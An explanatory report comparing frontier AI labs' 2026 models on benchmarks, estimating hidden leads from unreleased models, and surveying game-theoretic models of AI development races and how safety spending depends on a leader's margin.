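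The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. In Anthropic's launch results for Fable 5.2, the model scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Those results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days later.

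Other tests favour OpenAI. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 very hard tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite a weak result in software engineering. Astra also leads a test in which models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot, according to *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong). The last row of the table, a software engineering test, comes from Hindustan Times.

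| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 174 | 174 | 169 |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | 82% | 65% | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | – | about 21% |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% | – |
| Humanoid robot simulation | 57.5 | 71.0 | 46.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | – | 65.5% |

In the robot simulation, Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and 13.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so a single OpenAI release reversed the order.

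These gaps are smaller in months than they look in points. On Epoch AI's office tasks, the best published score before 9 November was also 65%, so GPT-6.2 Astra was eight days behind on the backward-looking measure when it came out. How long OpenAI will need to reach 82% is harder to estimate, because its scores on these tasks did not rise between the two Astra models. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored 16.1% in the July results reported in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). Anthropic's best score therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 in the five months between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, a twofold difference in scores is a lead of just under four months.

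Anthropic may have a more lasting advantage in freelance work than in general capability. In July, Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high on the index as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.3%), and in November Anthropic's score was twice OpenAI's. But both comparisons were between a new Anthropic model and one that OpenAI had already replaced or soon would. The lead in mathematics has been less stable. In June, Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest FrontierMath problems against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, OpenAI held the record on the mathematics version of the ECI.

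The gap between models also depends on spending, because a model can work on a problem for longer at a higher "effort" setting, which costs more. The blogger Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but that one setting lower it ties with its rivals at 62. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting, so the difference in cost looks larger than it would be for most users.

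Safety filters also make the models harder to compare. Filters on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues publish two GDPx rankings. One includes those fields and shows what customers can get from each product, while the other excludes them and is closer to what the underlying models can do. The second is more useful for questions about safety margins.

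### A tie that hides a lead

Suppose that companies A and B both release a model on 1 December, and both models score 170 on the ECI. Neither company leads on released models. B finished training its model on 1 November and tested it for a month, while A finished on 1 September and tested for three months. During those three months, A trained a successor that scores 174, and A's engineers already use it.

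A had a 170-point model two months before B did. A now has a 174-point model, and its lead is three months, the time B would need to get from 170 to 174 at 16 points a year. If B has an unreleased model that scores 172, A's lead is a month and a half. If B's unreleased model scores 176, B leads by a month and a half.

The released scores are identical in all three cases. A knows about its own unreleased model but not B's, so it cannot tell whether it has three months for safety work or none. This uncertainty also matters in formal models of such races.

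In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model, but Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI didn't sell a model that good until July, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162 to Mythos Preview's 161. That was about four and a half months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview and three months after Anthropic announced it. Both figures probably overstate Anthropic's lead, since OpenAI's staff must have had Sol for some time before its release.

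### From training to release

GPT-4 had one of the longest known delays between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it seven months later, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. OpenAI used the time for testing and safety work, and it lost little of its lead because no rival was close to matching the model.

The delays known from 2026 are mostly shorter. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, more than three months after its staff first had a model of this class. Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* describes Fable 5 as a deliberately constrained version of Mythos. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI spent weeks previewing its mathematical results and explaining why its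 cyber capabilities needed stronger safeguards, according to *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*.

None of these 2026 dates marks the end of training. Staff access may begin weeks after training ends, or while some training continues. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data, can set an upper limit on the delay between the end of training and release. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2. Training cannot have ended before then, so the delay before its release on 9 November was at most about five months and may have been much less.

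Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch. After the withdrawal, the best model on sale was weaker than it had been the day before, but Anthropic's actual position relative to OpenAI was unchanged.

### Estimating a hidden lead from outside

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence about an unreleased model. In November it released a chart of its base models' loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and a base model is one that hasn't yet been trained in specific skills. Parekh reads the loss as about 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. Loss fell by 0.07 in the four months or so between the releases of Sol and Astra. At that pace, the unreleased model is just under two months ahead of Astra, but the figures are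 rounded readings from a chart, so the lead could be anywhere from one month to two and a half.

The loss record cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the numbers can't be compared across companies, and loss leaves out what models gain from reasoning at length. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has asked other developers to publish their losses too. If they did, outsiders could see how fast each company was improving. To see which was ahead, they would need the companies to test their models on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had trained on.

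Official safety reports sometimes contain clues about unreleased models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls Astra the first model OpenAI is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had met the threshold earlier.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, can see unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR employee-like access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Zvi, in *AI #197*, calls the OpenAI arrangement "at least some form of embedded evaluators". METR now works inside both leading companies, so it is the outsider best placed to compare them. But each company can require redactions, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication,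 during which a two-month lead may be gone. Embedded evaluation also provides no information about companies that have not given the evaluator access.

Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute without its cooperation, because chip orders, data centres and financial filings leave public traces. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. These are promises to buy compute over several years, so they do not show how much each company has running now, or how much of that trains new models instead of serving customers. They also do not measure how skilfully a company uses its compute. Meta had far more money for chips than most of its rivals but was still 19.5 months behind in February.

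Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because a proof that passes a computer check is correct whoever found it. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported on 7 November that an Anthropic model not yet on sale had helped to prove a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Fable 5.2 went on sale two days later. If it was the model behind the proof, the proof revealed a lead over publicly available models that was about to end.

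Later that month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Google announced proofs of its own. A proof shows the least a model could do by a certain date with the right people helping. It does not show how many other problems the model failed on or how much the people contributed, and the company chooses when to publish. A rival that announced no proof may still have had a model that could have done the same, since it may never have tried.

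On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This suggests that these models are close in at least this field. However, the companies are withholding their methods, and without the dates of the two discoveries, outsiders cannot tell whether one company was days or months ahead of the other.

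## A 2013 model in which the lead limits the leader's safety

A leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is still has to decide how much of its lead to use for safety, and the right amount depends on what the follower will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes this choice using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the report, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. Many later models of AI races build on it.

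### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

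A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have a high e without being hostile, for example if it would lose its whole market to a friendly competitor.

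With two teams, the lead is the difference between their capabilities. The model measures it in units of capability rather than time, and one unit is the head start that complete safety would use up. If complete safety took ten months of work, a lead of 0.2 would be two months.

### Why a short lead forces risk

Suppose that both teams know both capabilities and that the leader chooses safety s₁. A follower that accepts defeat can expect (1 − e) × s₁. To win instead, it has to undercut the leader's safety by slightly more than the lead, which gives it a payoff just below s₁ − lead. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

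s₁ − lead > (1 − e) × s₁, or, rearranged, s₁ > lead / e

The paper's result is that the most safety the leader can choose and still win is the smaller of 1 and lead/e. If the leader chooses more than that, the follower has a reason to reduce its own safety and overtake it.

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and both teams start at complete safety, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader then cuts its own safety enough to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. They stop there because the follower now expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it wins or loses. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

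| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Disaster risk | Highest risk in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

At an enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions, and the leader can take only as many as its lead allows, as in the simple safety margin. At lower enmity, the follower also takes some precautions, and the leader can match those and use its lead to add more. An extra 0.1 of lead allows 0.1 more safety when enmity is 1 and 0.2 more when it is 0.5.

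The table includes the last column because the paper's result is not the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone). Armstrong and colleagues explain why the follower will not undercut a leader whose safety is lead/e. But in equilibrium the leader must also have no reason to be safer. If ties go to the leader, it can raise its safety to the follower's safety plus the lead and still win, so it will stop at lead/e only if the follower chooses exactly (1 − e) × lead/e. If the follower chooses less, the leader must choose less too, and the follower still gains nothing by changing its choice. The leader's safety in equilibrium can therefore be anywhere from the lead itself up to lead/e, or up to 1 if that is smaller.

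The riskier equilibria are less believable, because in them the follower picks a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win. They also disappear once luck plays a part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the team with the lower score some chance of winning and proved that the race with known capabilities then has a single equilibrium. As the role of luck shrinks to nothing, that equilibrium approaches the 2013 paper's figures for the leader and the matching ones for the follower. The 60%, 80% and 0% are therefore the right figures to use, although the model's rules alone do not guarantee them.

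### Enmity, more teams and the effect of information

To find the average risk before anyone knows who is ahead, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. With n teams, the equilibrium safety levels, each capped at 1, are

- μ / (e × n) if teams know nobody's capability, including their own
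- c / (e × n − e + 1) if each team knows only its own
- lead / e for the winner if everyone's capability is public

The paper's formulas give the following disaster risks for μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

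Higher enmity raises the risk because a team that minds losing more will accept more danger to avoid it. More teams usually raise it too, because the top two are then more likely to be close. With public capabilities and μ = 2, the average gap between first and second is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. If the existing teams' capabilities are fixed, adding a team far behind the second does not change the risk, just as the safety margin of a leader that acts alone depends on its nearest rival. More teams lower the risk only when teams know just their own capability and μ is high. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

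*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching the goal now has negative value for them, because a disaster would also hit any firm that dropped out.

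The paper finds, surprisingly, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team without this knowledge gains little by skimping on safety. With two teams and μ = 2, cutting safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points. If it knows that its rival is just ahead, the same cut can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Private knowledge is usually less dangerous than public knowledge because the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weaker still. With public knowledge, strong teams also take large risks when they are close together, which happens more often. Private knowledge is more dangerous when μ and enmity are both low. With both at 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

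Much of this finding depends on the rule that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* traces the race to the bottom to this "cliff". Without the cliff, a team has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a small loss of safety. Suppose two equal teams each have an 80% chance of building a safe system, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52% by lowering its chance of safety to 72%. Even at an enmity of 1, its expected payoff would fall from 0.40 to 0.37, so it would not make the trade.

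Emery-Xu and colleagues studied the cliff systematically. In their version the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × score advantage))

where m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small advantage counts. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above about 6. At that value, a team 0.1 ahead wins 65% of the time. Below it, openness helps, because teams that learn they are far apart stop competing so hard. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge at every value of m.

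They illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 set off a close race in space. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the Americans built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four, and accurate information might have slowed them down. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, but they do show that secrecy can speed up a race as well as slow it. OpenAI's proposal that developers publish their training losses would therefore add to the danger if a company a few weeks ahead captured nearly all the gains, and would probably reduce it if coming second were still profitable.

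### What keeps safety above zero

Taken literally, the formula lead/e implies that two teams that are level take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in November 2026 and still took some, so they must have reasons for safety that the model leaves out.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several pressures on companies to make their products safe. Customers pay more for products they trust, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Courts can make it pay for the harm, and regulators can fine it or set minimum standards. Staff may also care about the effects of what they build. These pressures explain why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, thought the pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge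 how safe a complex model is, and often neither can its developer or a regulator. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A very large disaster could cost more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full harm. A company that dislikes one country's rules can also move to another.

The 2013 model can represent such pressures as a minimum level of safety for every team. Suppose that customers, courts and regulators together keep any team from going below 0.3. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can then choose 0.5 without being overtaken. The disaster risk is 50% at either level of enmity, down from 60% and 80%. A minimum helps most when enmity is high, because the follower would otherwise take the least care. A minimum of 0.2 would have no effect in the first case, where the follower was already at 0.2.

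A floor on safety can also arise without outside pressure if some safety work pays for itself. The 2013 model assumes that every precaution slows development, and newer work often does the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that safety comes at the expense of capability and gives governments two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Yet an AI system that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should increase spending on preventing many kinds of accident. It also finds that companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. The trade-off in the 2013 model probably describes protection against rare disasters fairly well and everyday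 reliability badly. Askell and colleagues note that the argument for a race needs only a weaker assumption, that a dollar spent on safety adds less speed than a dollar spent elsewhere.

### Who pays for a disaster

In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but making it worse still encourages caution. If winning is worth 100 to a team, a rival's success 50 and a disaster 0, enmity is 0.5, because a rival's success falls half as far short of winning as a disaster does. If a disaster is worth −100 instead, a rival's success falls only a quarter as far short, and enmity drops to 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, this doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

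Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two rivals choose when to deploy a dangerous technology, and the size of a shared disaster does not affect their decision because each faces the same chance of ruin whether it moves first or second. A larger disaster only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. The two models differ on whether a developer can reduce the danger by holding back. In the 2013 model it can, because a follower can overtake the leader only by being less safe. Tan's conclusion fits better if the danger comes from the technology itself, regardless of how careful the company deploying it is.

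In both models, a disaster deters developers more if it mainly hurts the one responsible. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls only on developers that ignore safety. A smaller change to the 2013 model is to fine the team that causes a disaster half the value of the prize. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower then stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety is down to 0.8, rather than 0.4 without the fine, so the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Tan also recommends private liability, but accepts that nobody could collect damages after a disaster that ended civilisation, so the threat of liability has to work beforehand.

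### Sharing the prize

The other way to weaken the race is to make losing less costly. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes, and d measures how much companies dislike the donation, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by

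(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity starts at 0.5, the leader can maintain complete safety once enmity falls to 0.2. Lowering enmity that far takes a pledge of two-thirds of the prize if d is 0.25. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.83, because it keeps or values most of a prize that a disaster would probably have destroyed. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.67.

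Companies therefore have the most to gain from a clause when the race is most dangerous. A leader with a lead of 0.5 in the same race already has complete safety and would only be giving money away. Bova and colleagues also found that most companies would still prefer the clause after learning who was ahead, so the promise has some chance of lasting. The clause's main weakness is enforcement, because a company that had just won control of a transformative technology might be powerful enough to ignore the contract. The clause also works only if companies value the donations, and in the model it takes effect only if every competitor signs.

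### One decision and a fixed lead

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once. Real companies release several AI models a year and can respond to a rival's behaviour, which changes what they can gain from cooperating. Askell and colleagues describe the choice with four payoffs. Suppose a company gets 8 if both it and its rival are careful, 10 if only the rival is, 0 if only it is, and 3 if neither is. The company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. If a fine or the prospect of retaliation reduces the 10 to 6, being careful is the better choice for any company that is more than 60% sure its rival will be careful too. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close competitors, because a careless company then has more to gain. They think single-decision models tend to be too pessimistic, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly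 can build trust and retaliate, but very fast progress could bring back the conditions of a single decision. More recent theoretical models let companies watch each other and adjust over time.

Even with one decision, a binding promise would change the outcome. OpenAI pledged in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a follower that did this would let the leader choose complete safety, and the follower's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The promise would have to be irrevocable, because a leader at complete safety is easy to overtake. A promise by the leader works less well. If the leader committed to complete safety, the follower would win with a safety level of just under 0.8. The risk would fall from 60% to about 20%, but the leader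 would lose the race and be no better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, one firm's credible commitment to caution in their model leads its rivals to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

The model also treats the lead as fixed before the race starts, but a leader can widen it by investing in capability or shrink it by sharing what it knows. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries in exchange for the follower giving up a dangerous line of development. This bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when being first is very valuable, it works only for gaps of intermediate size. In such a race, a leader might do better to give up part of its lead than to use all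 of it for precautions.

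## A 2026 model in which a leader may wait for its follower

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the 2013 model's single decision with a race in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment. They find that a leader interested only in its own profits will sometimes slow down and let its follower catch up, because two firms that are level can hold each other to a safe pace. Their model builds on economists' work on patent races, in which a leader has no such reason to wait.

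### A small lead can end a race

In a patent race, firms pay for research until one makes an invention, and only the winner gets the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can make the other firm give up immediately. In the paper's simplest model, a firm's chance of making the invention rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both stayed to the end would lose money. If both keep going, the leader is the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival that never quits. From then on, the follower can expect only losses. It can foresee this, so it quits at the start, even if its chance of making the invention first is almost as good as the leader's.

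A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of getting ahead. It can have that hope when research has several stages, because with luck a firm that is behind may still finish the first stage before its rival. It can also have that hope when firms are slow to learn of each other's progress. In another of the 1983 models, firms advance one or two steps per period, two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and each firm sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. A follower two steps behind quits, because even a double step leaves it behind. A follower one step behind may try to catch up before its rival notices.

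Suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 0.8 and a double step costs 2. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. In equilibrium, the leader takes an unnecessary double step 60% of the time as a precaution, and the follower quits 76% of the time and tries to catch up the other 24%. If the firms could observe each other twice as often, a follower would compete only when it was within half a step of the leader. As the delay in information shrinks to zero, any lead is enough to make the follower quit.

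Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, asked how far ahead a firm must be to make its rival give up. The answer depends on each firm's distance from the finish and also on how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficient it is, because a firm with an advantage in any of these can credibly threaten to outspend its rival. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, solved an example in which progress rises with the square root of spending and both firms are equally patient. A firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up. The winner then goes at the speed it would choose if it were alone.

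When the model includes luck, the follower never gives up completely. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder when the gap is small. Vickers's thesis includes a version in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. The table is based on the solution to that version, with effort scaled so that each firm's is 100 when the two are level.

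| Leader's lead in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

A leader three stages ahead cuts back on research because research is expensive and its rival has almost stopped doing it. If the same were true of AI, a long lead would slow progress at the frontier even if no one worried about safety.

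Vickers also studied a series of patents, each of which gives its winner the best technology until the next patent is won. The firm that is behind always wins the next patent if the two firms' combined profits are higher when their technologies are close. This tends to happen when competition for customers is mild and each invention is a modest improvement. When the firms compete fiercely on price, the leader keeps winning. First place among American AI companies changes often, which looks more like the case where the follower wins, but Vickers's model is only a rough guide because it leaves out luck and gives each firm one bid per patent.

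### A danger that both firms share

Fudenberg and Koh replace the finishing line with profits that arrive continuously and add the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, that stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. If the firms pause, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with the existing models. If the frontier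 is 0.2 above the threshold and g is 0.5, this takes 0.4 units of time.

A firm's rate of profit is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability raises its profits by 22%, and its rival's profits fall by about 10%. If both add 0.1, both firms' profits rise by about 11%. Firms discount later profits at a rate r. Research itself costs nothing, so unlike in a patent race, a follower never quits to save money.

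### Why the follower races

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader does whatever suits it best. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold and move along it at speed g when they reach it. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime.

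The follower races even in the pacing pattern because its progress is safe. The hazard depends on the frontier, which the follower does not advance while it is behind. Its progress raises its own profits and shortens the leader's wait. If the follower moved slowly, waiting would cost the leader more, and the leader would be more likely to race.

A leader on the threshold can race, or it can drop to speed g and wait. Waiting shrinks the lead and reduces the leader's profits, but it keeps both firms safe. Once they are level, the follower will pace too. A leader already above the threshold can also race a little further and then pause. This can be worthwhile when the hazard rises gradually, because a short run adds capability at little extra risk. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, a leader that is going to wait should start waiting at once.

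### When pacing can last

A firm that paces gives up 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If its rival slows down too, the firm's profit growth rate falls by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. If the rival keeps racing, the rate falls by (1 − g)α. In return, the firm avoids a hazard. That hazard would reduce expected profits in the same way as slower growth does, so the two can be compared directly.

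The hazard normally rises during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. Their main theorem divides all cases into three, shown here with the numbers for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible outcomes |
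|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing can last, and always racing cannot |

"Can last" means that neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour, from any position the two firms might reach. The theorem assumes that firms respond only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to the past, for example by pacing until either one races and then racing forever. If the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, so the lower cutoff stays the same.

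Firms that respond to the past can also cooperate in a way that is more profitable but less safe. If the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and the firms are patient enough, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both then earn more than they would by pacing, even though the frontier is above the threshold. Cooperation between AI companies would therefore not guarantee safety, even if they all feared a disaster.

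A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, and so does patience, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later part of a race. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. It lowers the effective hazard, but it lowers the cutoffs by more, because firms then give up less growth by pacing.

### Two outcomes from the same starting point

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses the values in the table, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. If the firms race from the threshold, the chance of disaster is about 33% by time 0.5 and 80% by time 1. They may still race because they discount the future so heavily that profits one unit of time away count for only 5% of their value.

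The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces at 0.5 while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have a capability of 0.30. The leader's gain depends on what the follower does next. The table gives the leader's expected total profits as a multiple of its starting rate of profit. The first value follows from the model's formulas, and Fudenberg and Koh report the other two.

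| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader waits, and both firms then pace | 0.3699 |
| The leader waits, the follower keeps racing, and the leader then races too | 0.3396 |
| The leader races at once | 0.3448 |

If the leader waits for a follower that will keep racing, it loses its whole lead and postpones the danger by only 0.2 units of time, which leaves it about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced at once. If the follower will pace, waiting makes the leader 7% better off. A leader that is unsure which kind of follower it faces should therefore wait if it puts the chance of pacing above roughly 17%.

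The follower has no reason to break the arrangement when it catches up. If both firms pace from then on, each expects 0.40 times its rate of profit at that moment, against 0.3448 if both race. Each sees immediately when the other speeds up, so neither can get ahead unnoticed. The main obstacle is that the leader has to move first. In this middle range, a public promise to pace, or a call like Amodei's, could change the outcome by changing what the leader expects of its follower, even without changing either firm's profits.

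A longer lead also makes the leader less willing to wait, whereas in the 2013 model it lets the leader take more precautions. In this example, a leader on the threshold will wait for a follower up to about 0.29 behind. If the follower is further back, the leader races even if it is sure that the follower would pace once it caught up, because the wait would be longer, the leader would have more profit to lose, and the benefits of joint pacing would come too late to be worth much.

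Faster safety research can make the leader's choice independent of its follower. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the rest of the example stays the same, the effective hazard falls to 0.45, but the upper cutoff falls below it, to 0.4. The leader then prefers to pace for as long as it has a lead, even against a rival that will never slow down. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that no matter how fast safety advances, racing remains possible if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance.

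### How long work can stay hidden

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model hidden for a fixed time, L, before releasing it. The model brings in profits and creates danger only once it is released. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has gained a lead of (1 − g) × L, which it keeps because both firms race afterward.

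If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any delay. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any delay, because a developer gains nothing by racing alone even if nobody ever responds. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than a critical time, at which racing in secret is as profitable as pacing.

This result requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff. The rising hazard in the previous example fails this condition, but a constant hazard of 0.9 meets it and gives the same effective hazard. The firms start level on the threshold, and their other values are unchanged.

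| Release delay | Lead gained in secret | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

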